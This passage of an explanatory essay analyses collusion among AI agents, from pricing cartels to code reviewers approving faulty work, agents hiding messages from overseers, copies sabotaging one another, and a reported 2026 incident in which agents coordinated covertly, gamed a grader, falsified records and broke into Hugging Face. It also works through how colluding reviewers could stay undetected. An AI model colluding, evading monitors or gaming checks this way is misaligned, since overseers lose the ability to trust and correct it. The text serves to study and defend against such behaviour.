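Collusion that leaves no recognisable evidence in the agents' messages or reasoning is *shown unprompted* in small markets where prices are visible and agents can collude silently. The agents' prices could still reveal the collusion, but the experiments did not test whether a regulator watching a real market would notice. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

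Agents that collude by talking are easier to catch. For example, a search of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages for prices would have found its proposal for a price floor.

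## From price cartels to other covert coordination

AI agents that sell nothing can still cooperate against the wishes of the people they serve. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word collusion for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Most definitions concern rivals who could gain by cooperating at someone else's expense, but this one also includes unwanted cooperation between agents whose interests already align. Hammond and colleagues point out that several AI safety methods depend on one AI system checking or challenging another, and may fail if the two collude.

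The comparison with price cartels only partly fits agents that all want the same outcome. Price-fixers monitored, paid and punished one another because each could gain by cheating the rest. Agents with a common goal have no such incentive to cheat, and may need little more than a shared plan.

### Rivals and partners

In Harrington's two-price market, a firm that undercuts its rival earns 6 and leaves the rival with 1, for combined earnings of 7. Combined earnings are 8 if both firms price high and 4 if both price low. An agent that maximized combined earnings would always price high, because this raises the total from 7 to 8 if the other firm prices high and from 4 to 7 if it prices low. Two such agents could maintain the monopoly price without sales reports, payments or threats.

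Partly shared aims work less well. Suppose each agent counts the other's profit half as much as its own. Undercutting is then worth 6.5 to an agent and keeping the high price is worth 6, so it still undercuts. The victim doesn't retaliate, because it also values the cheat's profit. The outcome is worth 4 to the victim (its own profit of 1 plus half of the cheat's 6), and cutting its price in return would reduce that to 3.

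In this market, retaliation stops being worthwhile once each agent values the other's profit a quarter as much as its own, but undercutting remains tempting until that weight reaches two-thirds. Mild concern for a partner could therefore weaken a cartel by removing the threat of a price war while leaving the temptation to cheat.

Agents with the same goal can still fail to cooperate, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. The agents may, for example, choose incompatible strategies or have no time to share what they know.

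### Three agents that review one another's work

Suppose a company has three AI agents that write software. Each finishes one piece of work a day, the other two review it, and a single objection blocks it. An agent earns 10 points when its own work passes. Three pieces in ten contain a fault, which a careful reviewer always finds. Each agent therefore earns an average of 7 points a day if all three review carefully, and 10 if they approve everything.

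With these rewards, the agents hardly need a cartel, because no reviewer gains by objecting and so none has an incentive to break a plan to approve everything. The company could create that incentive by giving each reviewer a bonus for every real fault it reports. The table shows the average daily points per agent.

| Bonus per fault | All review carefully | All approve everything | Discount factor that self-interested agents need to keep approving | All submit faulty work and report it |
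|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 10 | Any | 0 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 6 | 10.6 | 10 | None is enough | 12 |

With a bonus of 2, a reviewer that breaks the agreement finds 0.6 faults a day in its partners' work and gains 1.2 points. If the others respond by reviewing carefully from then on, it loses 1.8 points on every later day. Keeping to the agreement is worthwhile if 1.8δ/(1−δ) is at least 1.2, which requires δ to be at least 0.4. Members of a price cartel face the same trade-off. A bonus of 6 removes the reviewers' reason to collude, because careful reviewing then earns them more than approving everything.

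A group that cared only about its total reward would respond differently. With a small bonus, it would still approve everything, and nobody would have to enforce the plan. With a bonus of 6, it would earn the most by submitting faulty work on purpose, because the two reviewers together earn 12 points for reporting a fault and the author gives up only 10. Self-interested agents could try this too, but each would be tempted to submit sound work while its partners submitted faults. Agents with a shared aim will therefore exploit a bonus that can make self-interested agents honest.

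This scheme has simpler terms than most cartels, because the agents follow a single rule, "approve everything", and have no quotas to divide. Copies of one model might arrive at that rule without exchanging a message. Agreement would be harder if the rule had exceptions, for instance for faults that would make the software fail at once, because the reviewers might disagree about which faults those were.

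Compliance is also easy to check. An author sees the same day whether its work passed and who objected, so the agents need no sales tables or auditors. Anonymous reviews would make checking harder, because the author would see that there was an objection but not which of the two reviewers made it. Agents with a shared aim would still have reason to identify the reviewer, since the objection might be a mistake they could correct.

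Compensation matters only if the scheme harms some agents more than others. Suppose the company replaces one agent whenever approved software fails. Self-interested agents would want something in return for taking that risk, but their partners already approve all their work and have little else to offer, so the scheme could easily collapse. Agents with a shared aim could let the one with the least to lose take the blame.

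Self-interested reviewers can punish an offender by starting to review its work carefully. This is a better punishment than a price war because they lose nothing by it, may earn a bonus and appear to the company to be doing good work. It fails only against an agent whose work is sound. Agents with a shared aim would have little use for punishment, because a partner that objected would either have misunderstood the plan or have different instructions.

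One objection blocks a piece of work, so the company can break up the group by replacing a single reviewer with one that follows the rules. But this works only if the replacement keeps following them, and in Cahyono's checking task many new agents adopted their partner's habit while the reward continued.

A shared aim helps least with staying hidden. If staff recheck one approved piece in twenty at random, they will find a fault about every 22 days. The jump in the approval rate from 70% to 100% is also conspicuous. Returning to 70% would look normal but would wipe out the agents' gain. They could compromise on 85%, which leaves each of them 1.5 points a day better off, but then they would have to decide whose faulty work to reject. Self-interested agents would again have to divide a loss among themselves, although they could take turns.

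If staff also read the agents' messages, the group might need a code. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer in 26% of attempts, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. The models succeeded more often when the sender and receiver shared knowledge that the overseer lacked. The experimenters had told the models to hide the messages, so this ability is *shown only when instructed*.

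The simplest safeguard is to take the final decision away from the group. When Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, it asked them to review one another's findings but left each verdict to a separate arbiter agent. This removes most of what agents could gain by reviewing one another favorably, unless the arbiter shares the reviewers' leanings. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different model family.

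### Whether copies of a model share aims

Three reviewers built on the same model may have identically worded goals, such as "get your work approved", that favor different outcomes, because each agent's goal concerns its own work. Similarly, the competing sellers in many of the pricing experiments were copies with identical instructions.

Copies tend to make the same choices. In a writing workshop that Anthropic ran, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. But similar choices can be bad for the group. In another experiment, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all tried to get their own jobs through first by flooding the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and nearly all of them ended up with nothing. In one run, they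 sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

In theory, similarity could remove the temptation to cheat even between agents that care only about themselves. Suppose a seller in Harrington's market expects its copy to make the same choice with probability p. Pricing high is worth 4p + (1−p), and pricing low is worth 2p + 6(1−p), so the high price is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. This calculation treats the seller's own choice as evidence about what the copy will do, an approach called evidential decision theory. Hammond and colleagues cite research on whether AI agents might cooperate with similar opponents in this way.

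Anthropic's agents did not cooperate this way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they all defected at once. Either they did not treat their own choices as evidence of what the others would choose, or they did not expect the others to match them. Cartels of copies therefore have a weakness that human cartels lacked, because their members are so similar that a reason to cheat that occurs to one may occur to all of them at once.

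Conflicting instructions led copies to work against one another. When Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in different languages, none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. With every model it tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The copies disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

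Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and each run lasted up to four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. The Mythos agents often locked the others out before negotiating, so greater capability did not make them peaceful from the start.

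The sabotage is strong evidence that running on the same model does not give agents a shared aim when their instructions conflict. But the Mythos 5 truces suggest that capable agents may not stay opposed for long, even with conflicting instructions. A truce is not necessarily collusion against the people in charge, since in many of the successful runs the agents cleaned up their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. A truce comes closer to collusion when agents settle the conflict among themselves and drop a user's orders, as some Mythos 5 agents did after their performance contests.

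A company could therefore make its three reviewers less likely to collude by giving each a different job, but different instructions alone may not be enough. If the company rewards all three for the team's total output, it gives them a shared aim.

### Agents that organised themselves in 2026

The largest known case of unauthorised coordination between AI agents began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on difficult hacking tasks. The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI examining the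 records. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one unreleased model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents had good reason to cooperate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set that no OpenAI model had solved. Many of the tasks were impossible, so the agents looked for a general way to make the automated grader pass them anyway. One agent's success did not lower another's score, and a trick that worked for one could work for all. In a price cartel, by contrast, a customer who goes to one seller is lost to the others.

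The agents reached agreement quickly. Within three hours of the first message on the main message board, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. One agent acted as a coordinator, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and many of the agents it chose passed parts of the work to others. The agents also developed rules for asking one another to wait and for vetoing a plan. When one asked whether it could email a stranger to request data, another vetoed it and the first complied. Agreeing on a joint plan outside a market is therefore *shown unprompted*, on a much larger scale than in any of the pricing experiments.

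The agents based their shared plan on a false belief about the grader. Early on, they had worked out how to produce answers that it would have accepted, but they thought it would also check how they had obtained them. They had read the same description of the test and drawn the same wrong conclusion, so days of joint work did not improve their scores. A group of copies can evidently agree on something false and then organise around it very effectively.

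There is much less evidence about enforcement. Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task for information that would help the rest, which gave members a private reason to hold back. One agent proposed such an experiment but removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because it judged the risk too high. Another agent promised to take part in a different experiment and then tried to delay. A third told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result could save hundreds, adding "please honor commit". The agent that had tried to delay apparently went ahead, though Wijk and colleagues are not certain.

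The organisers relied on persuasion, and Wijk and colleagues describe no case in which an agent punished another for refusing. They avoided much of the need to compensate members, as a cartel would, by recruiting agents that had little time left or believed the grader would disqualify them anyway. An agent with a 5% chance of passing gives up far less than one with a 90% chance. This approach depends on a steady supply of members with little to lose.

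Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, in which an agent benefits from the others' work without contributing, and found that explicit trades were rare. An AI system classified the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack, and found that 97 hoped to learn something about the grader, while only 21 mentioned reciprocity or helping their peers or the group. The researchers did not check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to benefit, and the group held together without much altruism.

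Agents also broke the group's rules. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead. OpenAI quotes a complaint that another group had ignored requests to pause and was blocking shared work. Some agents refused to join the attack, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. It is unknown whether the group would have learned to punish such members if it had lasted. The main message board was busy for only about four days, and many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running partway through. Punishing members remains *not shown* outside markets.

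None of the agents told a human about the message board. The investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some of those thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. The agents most likely to report the board may also never have seen it. Anderson argues that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

The agents' secrecy probably did not keep the group going. Some agents falsified parts of their activity records, in about 7% of the transcripts, but these were small tests of ways to deceive the grader. Wijk and colleagues found only weak and infrequent signs of agents trying to hide from people. In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents communicating, but the staff who handled a related security incident in July did not realise what it meant. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring on the tests. When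 it later ran its current system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

These findings rely heavily on AI agents, which the investigators used to search the material because there was too much to read. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The message counts and main events are fairly reliable, but the finding that there was no punishment is less certain, because an analysis agent could have missed instances of it.

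Models from another developer have coordinated too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, and Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. According to Anderson, Mythos 5 agents also coordinated across runs that should have been separate. This is further evidence that agents can find one another and cooperate, but we can learn even less from it about what they would do to a partner that let them down.

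OpenAI believes that its agents' unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught agents to delegate work and talk to one another. Anderson expects other kinds of training to cause different problems. For example, if developers reward each agent for its share of a team's success, agents may leave the work to others, exaggerate their own contributions or hide their work so that nobody else can claim it. Because such agents would gain by cheating one another, they would need monitoring and punishment to collude for long, which the agents in July seem to have managed without.
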